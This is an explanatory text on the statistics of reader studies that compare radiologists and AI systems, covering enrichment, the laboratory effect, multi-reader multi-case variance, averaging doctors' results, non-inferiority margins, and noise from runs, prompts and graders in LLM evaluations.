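Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues had five radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, always first with no limit on recalls, then with a limit of 15% and finally with one of 10%. Median sensitivity fell from 80% to 55%. The limit probably caused the drop, because the set contained 20 cancers and a 10% limit allowed only 20 recalls, so a radiologist could catch every cancer only by making no false alarms. But the strictest limit always came last, so boredom or fatigue may also have contributed.

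### Fully crossed and split-plot designs

In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case under every condition. This gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, but it takes a lot of the readers' time. A split-plot study divides both readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers reads only its own group of cases.

One VIPER sub-study planned to divide 20 readers into four groups of five and 436 cases into four groups of 109. Each reader would read 109 cases in each format, for a total of 2,180 readings of film and 2,180 of digital. A fully crossed study with the same readers and cases would have needed 8,720 readings in each format. With 2,180 readings in each format, it could have covered only 109 cases.

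The split-plot design gets more from the same number of readings because opinions about the same mammogram tend to agree. If 19 radiologists have already judged a scan, one more judgement adds less than a first judgement of a new scan. Gallas expresses the gain in a formula for the variance of the difference in AUC, which is a measure of its uncertainty:

variance = V<sub>R</sub> / N<sub>R</sub> + V<sub>C</sub> / N<sub>G</sub>

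Here N<sub>R</sub> is the number of readers and N<sub>G</sub> is the number of groups. V<sub>R</sub> is the variation that shrinks as the study adds readers, and V<sub>C</sub> is the variation that shrinks as it adds groups, each with its own cases. Going from one group to four cuts the cases' contribution to a quarter and leaves the readers' contribution unchanged.

Splitting requires more cases, and a handful of cancers is too few to give a useful estimate of a reader's sensitivity. Gallas's rule of thumb is at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases per reader, and at least three readers per case.

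### Deciding the correct answer

Every score in a reader study depends on the reference standard. The FDA allows several kinds, including a biopsy or laboratory test, a later examination, the output of another device, and the judgement of a panel of clinicians.

A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but nobody biopsies thousands of women with normal mammograms, so studies usually rely on follow-up to establish that a woman was healthy. VIPER counted a woman as having cancer if pathologists confirmed one within 455 days of the mammogram. If the follow-up is too short, the study will count some slow-growing cancers as healthy cases, but if it is too long, radiologists may get the blame for missing a tumour that was not there yet. Miglioretti and colleagues dealt with this by using two periods, counting women as having cancer if they were diagnosed within 12 months and as healthy if they had no diagnosis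 for at least 24.

No later event can settle whether a mammogram looked suspicious enough to justify more tests, because that is a matter of judgement. Miglioretti and colleagues therefore also set up a panel of three senior specialists, who judged each mammogram independently and without knowing whether the woman had cancer. This gave the study two reference standards, cancer status and the panel's judgement, which could disagree. If a healthy woman had a worrying shadow on her mammogram, recalling her was a false alarm by cancer status but the right decision by the panel's standard. The panel's standard measures whether a decision was reasonable given what the radiologist could see, rather than whether it turned out well.

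When the three specialists disagreed, the majority view became the reference standard, and a meeting settled the cases that had no majority. The FDA does not prescribe a method, but it wants makers to describe theirs and, where appropriate, to include uncertainty in the reference standard in their confidence intervals. Dropping the disputed cases, though simpler, would leave only the easy ones.

If the three experts on a panel are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. A system that was always right would score only 97.2% against that majority. Real experts find the same cases difficult, so their errors are not independent and the majority will be wrong more often. A panel can therefore serve as a reference standard for a system that is clearly worse than the experts, but it cannot show that a system is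 better than they are.

The FDA also says that the clinicians who decide the correct answers should not take part as readers. They would be scored partly against their own opinions, and they may have had information that the other readers lack. The expert who marked the tumours for Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues did not act as a reader, and had the biopsy results and the women's earlier mammograms, which the readers did not have.

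### Enrichment and stress testing

The FDA permits enrichment in reader studies, which means including a larger share of patients with the disease than readers would see in practice. Makers must weigh the benefit of needing fewer cases against the effect on how readers behave. In VIPER's lowest-prevalence sub-study, each reader saw about 173 women, of whom about 18 had cancer. At the 0.8% prevalence among women with dense breasts in DMIST, each reader would have had to see about 2,200 women to see that many with cancer.

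Makers can also add unusually difficult cases, which the FDA calls stress testing. If most cases are easy, readers get them right with or without the device, and the study needs a very large sample to detect any benefit. In VIPER's two "challenge" sub-studies, nearly all the healthy cases were women for whom a radiologist in the original trial had wanted further evaluation. The VIPER readers recalled about six in ten of these healthy cases. Difficult cases show whether a device helps where help matters most, but they can also exaggerate its overall value. Software that helps readers with the hardest tenth of scans will look far more useful in a set of such scans than in a clinic.

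The difficult cases must still belong to the intended use, and the FDA's advice against choosing cases by the device's performance also applies. A study of software that looks for colon polyps of all sizes may include additional small polyps, because a polyp's size can be determined without running the software. Suppose instead that the software finds 70 of 100 difficult polyps and the maker builds the study from those 70. The software would then find every polyp in the study, and the study would show a much larger benefit to readers than they would get in a clinic.

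### Six sources of bias

An appendix to the guidance lists six biases that can affect a study of past cases. The examples below are imaginary.

| Bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The cases or readers do not represent those the device is for | Every reader works at the same teaching hospital |
| Spectrum | Important kinds of patient or reader are missing | The set has large tumours and clean scans but nothing in between |
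| Imperfect reference | The reference standard gets some cases wrong | The study counts patients as healthy without following them up |
| Verification | The analysis covers only patients whose true condition the reference standard established | Only patients with suspicious scans have a biopsy, so most missed cancers drop out |
| Reading order | Readers remember the case from the other condition | A radiologist recognises a scan seen with the device's marks a week earlier |
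| Context | The disease is much more common in the study than in practice, and readers adjust | Readers who expect many cancers start to recall doubtful cases |

Verification bias can be large. Suppose readers flag 80 of 100 cancers, and doctors biopsy every flagged patient but discover only five of the 20 missed cancers. The study's data would then include only 85 cancers, so its measured sensitivity would be 80 out of 85, or 94%, instead of the true 80%.

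Tests of general-purpose models are open to the same biases. *From Anatomy to Pathology* tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 92 still ultrasound images, with a textbook as the reference standard. Of these images, 63% showed an abnormality, far more than in most clinics, and textbook images tend to be clear examples, so a good score would have been hard to interpret. But the model did poorly, earning full marks on only 27 of the 58 abnormal images in the better of two test conditions.

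Researchers have studied context bias more directly by changing the share of diseased cases. The table gives VIPER's results for digital mammograms in its three "screening" sub-studies, which had a more ordinary mix of healthy cases. It also gives DMIST's results for women with dense breasts.

| Study | Women with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIST, in clinics | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
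| VIPER, low prevalence | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| VIPER, medium prevalence | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| VIPER, high prevalence | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |

VIPER's figures show the threshold shift described earlier, and the stable AUC supports the FDA's preference for ROC-based endpoints in enriched studies. Such shifts also occur outside laboratories and with X-rays other than mammograms. Willis (2012) found in clinical data that junior doctors' sensitivity and specificity on X-rays can change with prevalence, most plausibly because they adjust their threshold in response to earlier results.

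The largest change in the table, however, is between the clinics and the laboratory. Radiologists wrongly recalled 9% of healthy women in DMIST and 39% in VIPER's low-prevalence set, whereas a further fourfold rise in prevalence added only eight percentage points. Some of the jump may be due to prevalence, which was 13 times as high in that set as in DMIST. But VIPER's readers also had no patient histories or earlier mammograms, and their answers would not send any woman for needless tests.

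VIPER also failed to reproduce the main finding of the DMIST trial, that digital mammography clearly outperformed film. Film performed slightly better in all five VIPER sub-studies. Gallas and colleagues attribute this to differences in statistical analysis and image processing. The trial's original processing software was no longer available, and nobody had calibrated the monitors. VIPER therefore measured digital mammography as it was set up in that laboratory, which may have been worse than the version used in the trial.

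### The laboratory effect

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' recall decisions in a reader study with the decisions they had made on the same mammograms in the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists read a set with extra cancers, which included mammograms each had personally read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and they had also differed less from one another there.

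One explanation is that people take more care when a patient depends on them. Another is that they had more help in the clinic, where, as Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography*, computer-aided diagnosis was available but was missing from the laboratory part of that study. Their own study kept the available information as similar as possible. Ten readers from the New South Wales programme each reread 200 mammograms that they had reported in the past five years. Their answers agreed reasonably well with their original reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.72 to 0.73, compared with 0.77 when other readers took an identical test twice. It fell to 0.69 when readers did not have the women's earlier mammograms. This time the readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic.

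That reversal may come from how the team chose the cases. It aimed for sets in which the reader had missed half of the cancers in the clinic. When a set includes so many past mistakes, the reader's results will tend to look better the second time, regardless of where the second reading takes place. This effect is known as regression to the mean.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this problem by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread these over nine months so that cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were more common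 in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20%, but the difference could be due to chance.

Miglioretti and colleagues show how easily a difference in cases can be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. The radiologists had an average sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 91% in their everyday work, but 72–83% and 62–69% on the test sets. The test cases were harder than usual, which made the gap look like a severe laboratory effect. When radiologists (mostly other ones) had read the same mammograms in the clinic, their sensitivity had been about the same as on the test sets and their specificity even lower, at 47–62%.

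The same study found that radiologists' test scores were poor predictors of their performance in practice. In test sets with 15 cancers that were hard to see, the correlation between test and practice was 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity. In sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. A company that picks its "top experts" by their scores on a short test may not get the best practitioners.

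Where radiologists take the test probably matters little. *Radiologist Self-training* found no significant difference overall between radiologists who took test sets at a workshop and those who took them at their workplace. But both groups knew they were taking a test, so the comparison doesn't show whether real responsibility for patients changes how radiologists read.

### What this means for human baselines

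These studies disagree on whether experts become more or less skilled in a laboratory. They agree more about the threshold for recall, which tends to be lower when readers expect many cancers and face no consequences for false alarms. With no limit on recalls, the five radiologists tested by Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women, compared with the Australian standard of 10% for a first screening. Missing information can also increase false alarms. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most earlier studies found that access to previous mammograms reduces false alarms without changing how many cancers radiologists find.

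A human baseline from a reader study may therefore understate how well experts perform, particularly their specificity. For example, a program with 70% sensitivity and 75% specificity would beat the radiologists in VIPER's low-prevalence set on both measures. If it did equally well on 10,000 women like those in DMIST, 80 of whom have cancer, it would find 56 of the cancers, while radiologists performing as they did in the trial would find 46. But it would also recall about 2,480 healthy women, compared with about 890 for the radiologists. The laboratory result makes the program look better in every respect, but in practice it would find ten more cancers and needlessly recall almost 1,600 more women.

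This problem is less serious when a study compares radiologists with and without a device, because both arms take place in the laboratory and much of the distortion cancels out. It is much worse when a study compares radiologists with a program working alone, because only the radiologists have lost their patient histories and their usual reasons for caution. Experts are at a similar disadvantage when a developer pays doctors or lawyers to answer test questions and reports that its model beat them. A fairer study would give the experts the records, tools and time they have at work and, where the cases are real, also report what the original professionals decided.

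## How to compare an AI system with a group of experts

A reader study's result comes from one group of readers and one set of cases, but a hospital needs to know whether it applies to its own radiologists and patients. A multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) analysis therefore estimates how much the result could have changed with other readers and cases.

### Why both readers and cases count as samples

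An analysis that treats the readers as fixed supports a conclusion about new patients but only for those readers, while one that treats the cases as fixed supports a conclusion about new readers but only for those cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018) show how much this choice matters in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*. They started from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. They calculated how many patients a new study with five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05.

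| What the conclusion covers | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| New readers and new patients | 213 |
| Only these five readers, but new patients | 126 |
| New readers, but only these patients | 166 |

A study of 126 patients is too small to support a claim about radiologists in general. More readers would help. With eight readers, 134 patients would be enough for the broadest conclusion, but with three, even 2,000 would not. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study that aims to generalise to other readers. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 reader studies and found a median of six readers, not far above that minimum.

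Comparisons with language models can have the same weakness. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) compared several models with three radiologists on mammograms, using DeLong's test, which accounts for variation among cases but not among readers. Its results may hold for other patients, but they describe only those three radiologists.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

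Obuchowski and Rockette published the usual method for sampling both readers and cases in 1995, and researchers still use it, for example in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*. The method takes each reader's score under each condition, usually an AUC, and splits it into parts:

score<sub>ij</sub> = μ + τ<sub>i</sub> + R<sub>j</sub> + (τR)<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here *i* is the condition (say, with or without the device) and *j* is the reader. The overall average is μ, the effect of the condition is τ<sub>i</sub>, and the reader's general skill is R<sub>j</sub>. The term (τR)<sub>ij</sub> allows some readers to benefit more than others. The error, ε<sub>ij</sub>, comes from the choice of cases and from readers' own inconsistency.

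The study's result is the average score with the device minus the average score without it. The same readers contribute to both averages, so their general skill cancels out, but their errors cancel only partly. Everyone reads the same cases, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. The model describes this with three covariances, which measure how much two errors vary together. The last column gives illustrative values for AUC.

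| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reader-by-condition variance | How much readers differ in their true benefit from the device | 0.0004 |
| Error variance | How much one reader's score would vary from one set of cases to another | 0.0010 |
| Cov1 | Shared error between one reader's scores under the two conditions | 0.0005 |
| Cov2 | Shared error between two readers under the same condition | 0.0004 |
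| Cov3 | Shared error between two readers under different conditions | 0.0003 |

With *r* readers who all read every case under both conditions, the variance of the difference is:

variance = (2/*r*) × [reader-by-condition variance + error variance − Cov1 + (*r* − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Cov1 reduces the variance because part of each reader's error is the same in both conditions and cancels. The last term represents luck that all readers share but that favours one condition. For example, if the set happens to contain many tumours that the device finds easily, every aided score goes up, and averaging over more readers cannot remove the effect.

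With five readers, the values in the table give a variance of 0.4 × 0.0013 = 0.00052 and a standard error of about 0.023, the square root of the variance. The 95% margin of error is roughly 0.045, so if the device appears to raise the AUC by 0.04, the study cannot rule out that the device has no effect. With 20 readers, the standard error falls to 0.017 and the margin to about 0.033, so the same increase would be enough to rule out no effect.

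The next table shows the effect of adding cases as well. The error variance and all three covariances shrink in proportion, so doubling the cases halves them. Adding cases does not change the reader-by-condition variance, because that variance reflects real differences in how much each radiologist benefits.

| Readers | Standard error, original cases | Twice the cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
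| 5 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0 |

Adding readers without adding cases cannot reduce the standard error below 0.014. Dendumrongsup and colleagues write that having a second radiologist read the same 20 cases is more informative than giving the first radiologist 20 more. With the values used here, that is good advice for a study with up to three readers. With four readers, doubling the readers and doubling the cases help equally, and with five or more, doubling the cases helps more.

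The lower limit depends on the gap between Cov2 and Cov3. When the two conditions are very similar, this gap can be close to zero, and extra readers keep helping. A team therefore needs estimates from a pilot or a similar earlier study before it decides how to spend its budget.

The formula agrees with the power calculation in Hillis and Schartz, and it reproduces the result of the aorta study. Their estimates for that study give a standard error of 0.021. The reported difference in AUC was 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088. The interval extends about 2.1 standard errors on each side, more than the usual 1.96, because with only five readers, the estimate of how much readers vary is rough.

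When the answers are yes or no, researchers can model each answer instead of each reader's AUC. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 clinicians each assessed 25 patients drawn at random from a set of 195. The main model included a skill level for each clinician and a difficulty level for each patient, but assumed that the AI changed every clinician's odds of success by the same factor. A further check dropped that assumption, which is equivalent to adding the reader-by-condition term. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (Wen and Gallas, 2023) shows how to estimate reader and case variance for measurements, such as the density of immune cells in a tumour, when not every reader has read every case.

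### Comparing a program with several experts

Comparing a program working alone with a group of experts requires a slightly different calculation. *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, an online textbook chapter, treats the program as one more reader. It subtracts the program's score from each radiologist's score on the same cases, then tests whether the average difference is zero. Because the radiologists appear on only one side of the subtraction, differences in their general skill no longer cancel out. A study may therefore need more readers to show that a program beats radiologists than to show that it helps them.

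The chapter warns against treating the program's score as a fixed target when comparing it with the radiologists' average, because the program would have scored differently on other cases. In its example, nine radiologists and a program looked for cancers on mammograms. At a threshold where each raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases, the radiologists correctly located 71% of the cancers and the program 59%. Treating the cases as a sample rather than as fixed raised the p-value from 0.00015 to 0.04 and widened the 95% confidence interval for the gap from 8 to 16 percentage points to 0.4 to 23 points. The radiologists still did better, but the gap could be anything from negligible to very large.

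### The error in the "average doctor"

Studies often compare an AI system's sensitivity and specificity with the doctors' average sensitivity and average specificity. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) argues that this method consistently makes doctors look worse than they are, and cites a review in which at least 70% of papers comparing AI with clinicians used such averages.

Suppose one doctor has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and another has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. They may be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones and differ only in their threshold for calling a patient sick. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such thresholds vary from person to person and with how people weigh costs and benefits.

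The two doctors average 0.775 on both sensitivity and specificity. But the ROC curve bends outwards, so the midpoint between two points on it falls below the curve. Under the common assumption that suspicion scores for sick and healthy patients follow two normal distributions of equal width, both doctors lie on the same curve. At a specificity of 0.775, the sensitivity on that curve is about 0.87.

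Now suppose a program scores 0.80 on both measures. It beats the average doctor on each. But if its own curve has the same general shape, it would do worse than either doctor at that doctor's specificity:

| Specificity | Doctor's sensitivity | Program's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The simple average does measure how a clinic would perform if it assigned each patient to one of these doctors at random. The clinic would catch 77.5% of the disease and correctly clear 77.5% of the healthy patients, so switching to the program would improve its results. Getting the doctors to agree on a threshold halfway between theirs would improve them more, to about 83% on both measures. The program's apparent advantage comes from the doctors' inconsistent thresholds, not from better reading.

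Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend fitting a summary ROC curve through the doctors' individual results, as researchers already do when combining studies of a diagnostic test. They applied this to a well-known skin cancer study with 22 dermatologists. The program's curve passed above the point for the average dermatologist and had an AUC of 0.94, but the dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98). Only four of the 22 dermatologists were worse than the supposed average.

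They also reanalysed CheXNet, an early program that its developers said could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays at the level of radiologists. Averaging did little harm in this case, and the average lay close to the summary curve, but the study had only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia. CheXNet's developers had reported that it was significantly better than the average radiologist on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are right. In the reanalysis, CheXNet had an AUC of 0.77 and the radiologists had 0.73, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.83, so the radiologists could have been clearly worse than CheXNet or clearly better.

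The summary curve also has weaknesses. For most of the studies, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read the doctors' results off published graphs. If all the doctors use similar thresholds, most of the curve is a guess about how they would perform at thresholds nobody used. The alternative is to ask each reader for a rating on a fine scale, as VIPER did, and draw a curve for each reader. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that doctors do not make decisions this way. A study can reduce both problems with the summary curve by publishing each reader's yes-or-no results, so others can see how widely the thresholds vary.

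### Superiority, non-inferiority and the choice of margin

A developer may want to show that a system is better than experts (superiority) or only that it is not much worse (non-inferiority). For superiority, the whole confidence interval for the system's score minus the experts' score must lie above zero. For non-inferiority, it must lie above −M, where the margin M is the largest acceptable shortfall. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, for example, set a margin of five percentage points in advance, so the AI would pass if the lower end of the 95% interval was above −5 points.

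A result of "no significant difference" does not show that a system is as good as experts. In the aorta study, the two kinds of scan did not differ significantly (p = 0.0517), but the confidence interval for the difference reached 0.088. As Hillis and Schartz note, someone who considers a difference of 0.08 important could not rule it out. Small studies easily produce this kind of result because their intervals are wide. In a non-inferiority test, such a study will usually fail because its interval will extend below −M.

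*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) compared a Google program with ten radiologists on X-rays from 1,827 people in Zambia, 192 of whom had tuberculosis. The researchers adapted the Obuchowski–Rockette method to a program working alone and used a margin of five points. They set two thresholds for the program in advance, a main one that favoured sensitivity and an exploratory one meant to resemble the radiologists' performance.

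| Threshold and measure | Program | Radiologists | Difference in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, sensitivity | 87% | 76% | 11 (5.6 to 15) | Superior |
| Main, specificity | 70% | 82% | −12 (−16 to −7.2) | Failed non-inferiority |
| Exploratory, sensitivity | 78% | 76% | 1.8 (−3.3 to 6.4) | Non-inferior |
| Exploratory, specificity | 82% | 82% | 0.5 (−2.9 to 5.2) | Non-inferior |

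The program caught significantly more tuberculosis than the radiologists, but only by raising many more false alarms. At a threshold comparable to theirs, it performed about as well as they did. Even that comparison may slightly favor the program, because it uses the radiologists' average sensitivity and specificity. A study should therefore require a system to pass on both sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold, the one it will use in practice.

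There is no standard non-inferiority margin. In *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, a UK breast screening team noted that studies traditionally use ten percentage points, but it chose five and thought that even five might be too large. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* used a margin of 10% on AUC. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* allowed specificity to drop by five or ten points in return for less work for radiologists, but allowed no drop in sensitivity, because that would mean accepting more missed cancers.

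Converting a margin into a number of patients makes it easier to judge. If 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, a five-point loss of sensitivity means four more missed cancers, and a five-point loss of specificity means 496 more false alarms. A five-point margin can therefore be too generous for one measure and reasonable for the other. Trials can also set the margin on later patient outcomes, as the Swedish mammography trial MASAI did for cancers that appear between screening rounds.

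Stricter non-inferiority margins require larger studies. By Hillis and Schartz's method, if two kinds of scan are truly equal, showing non-inferiority within 0.05 takes as many readers and cases as detecting a difference of 0.05. With five readers like those in the aorta study, that means 213 patients. Five such readers could not show non-inferiority within 0.025 however many patients they saw, because they differ too much in how they respond to the two scans. Even a wide margin can require many cases. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) planned to show that an algorithm and human readers were within 0.10 of each other in the proportion of correct answers, which required at least 640 cases with four readers.

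A weak comparison group, such as experts working without their usual patient records, can make non-inferiority too easy to show. So can comparing each new version of a system only with the previous one. If each version only has to come within five points of the last, five successive versions that each lose four points will all pass, and the fifth will be 20 points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the same expert standard prevents this.

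### The rule of three for rare harms

Average scores are a poor measure of rare but serious failures, such as telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home. A tester who sees no such failures still needs to estimate how common they could be.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The limit of about 3/*n* mentioned earlier is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. With no failures in 3,000 cases, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, since 0.999<sup>3000</sup> is about 0.05. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 cases without a failure. One failure in 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

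A limit of 1 in 1,000 may sound reassuring, but a system that answers a million questions could still cause up to 1,000 failures. The limit is also valid only under certain conditions:

- Only cases where the failure could have happened count. If 30 of the 3,000 patients had a heart attack and the system caught them all, it could still miss nearly one heart attack in ten.
- Repeated answers are not new cases. Asking 100 questions 30 times each gives 3,000 answers but only 100 independent situations.
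- The grader has to notice the failures. If graders catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000.
- The cases must resemble those the system will meet in use.

### Runs, prompts and graders as sources of variation

*Chapter 10 Standalone CAD* treats a program's score on a given set of cases as fixed, because a conventional detection program gives much the same output every time. But a language model may answer the same question differently on another run, and its score can also depend on how the tester words the prompt and who grades the answer.

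*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of questions. Two models might each score 80% on 100 questions, one because it has an 80% chance of getting each question right and the other because it always gets the same 80 right. After one run, both scores have a standard error of four points. Averaging ten runs cuts the first model's standard error to 1.3 points but leaves the second's at four, which only additional questions would reduce.

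Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, differences between runs usually contribute more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question can greatly reduce the noise. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if each model answers each question once and the analysis ignores that the questions were the same. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to eight points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between two and four.

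Repeating the same questions cannot show how a model would do on others. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Using data from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark questions but not on the wider population. NIST prefers a mixed model like the one in the laryngeal study, with questions in place of patients. A claim that a model is ready for medical work needs evidence of accuracy on the wider population, because patients will bring problems that are not in the benchmark.

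Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds prompts and graders. Many tests use other language models as graders. Leaving out interactions, such as a grader being strict only on certain questions, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score becomes:

variance = V<sub>items</sub>/N + V<sub>prompts</sub>/P + V<sub>graders</sub>/G + V<sub>repeats</sub>/(N × P × G × R)

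An AI system's measured score depends on the test items, prompt wordings, graders and repeats, and adding more of one does not remove the uncertainty from the others. Similarly, adding readers to a reader study does not remove the uncertainty from using a fixed set of cases. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 items and graders' overall strictness has a standard deviation of three points. With one grader, the usual calculation ignores differences between graders and gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but the true standard error is about 3.3. Using 10,000 items would cut the first figure to 0.4 but the second only to 3.0. Keeping 1,000 items and using three graders would cut the true standard error to 2.1.

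Messing saw this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained that average more often because they were wider; the extra data narrowed them around one grader's opinion.

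The main source of variation differs between tests. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three AI graders accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items for another 17%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for under 3%. Messing had excluded a prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer. If the analysis had included that prompt and counted its cut-off replies as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70%.

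*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reported the opposite result from AILuminate, with variation between a model's answers 1.6 to 3.1 times the variation from grading. Its grading used a fixed panel of three models that mostly agreed, whereas the graders in AILuminate disagreed over borderline cases of harm. Researchers also cannot use a fixed panel to measure how much the scores would change with different graders. A small pilot that varies every factor is the safest way to find out where to spend the budget.

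An average can be stable even when the individual grades are not. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) ran the same AI grader twice on the same answers. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. This much variation may be acceptable for ranking models, but a single grade is weak evidence that a particular answer was safe.

Whether a grader's strictness matters also depends on the claim being tested. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes errors that change the ranking of answers from errors that move all scores up or down. A grader who takes five points off every answer leaves the ranking unchanged, but can make a model fail a 90% standard it would otherwise meet.

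The same graders should therefore mark both the AI system's answers and the experts', without knowing which is which. A grader's general strictness then cancels out of the comparison, just as a reader's general skill does when the same reader works with and without a device. A preference for one side's style still biases the result. If the AI system writes long, orderly answers and an AI grader prefers them, the grader will favour the system on every question, and adding more questions or experts will not correct this. Messing's model does not yet include this interaction between system and grader. A tester can look for it by using several graders, including human specialists, and checking whether the gap between the AI system and the experts depends on who does the grading.

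## Comparisons of general-purpose models with doctors on recorded cases

Many studies have compared general-purpose models with doctors, nearly all on recorded cases, where the correct diagnosis is known before the study begins. Most test the model alone, while a smaller number test people using a model, often with much less impressive results.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, a benchmark that tests how well doctors and AI systems find the facts they need for a diagnosis. It uses 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine chose for their difficulty and teaching value. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn, the doctor or AI system can ask about the patient's history and examination, order tests, or name a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

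A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. It refuses vague requests, so participants must name a particular blood test rather than ask for "blood work". If the original patient never had the test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the participant was on the wrong track. Another model, called the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the published diagnosis.

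Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one opposes expensive tests that would add little, and one checks for errors. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, suspected scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

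The table gives results for the NEJM cases from the study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Costs are estimates for the visits and tests each participant ordered.

| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 81% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 alone | 79% | $8,409 |
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors came from its underlying model, GPT-5, which alone was 43 points ahead of them. The panel of five added about four more points. The panel had a larger effect on costs, which it cut by about a third.

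Extra testing does not explain the lead either. In the 2025 study, doctors who spent more on tests tended to get more cases right, so spending more could improve accuracy to some extent. But when given a budget, MAI-DxO spent less than half as much as the doctors and still got 81% of cases right.

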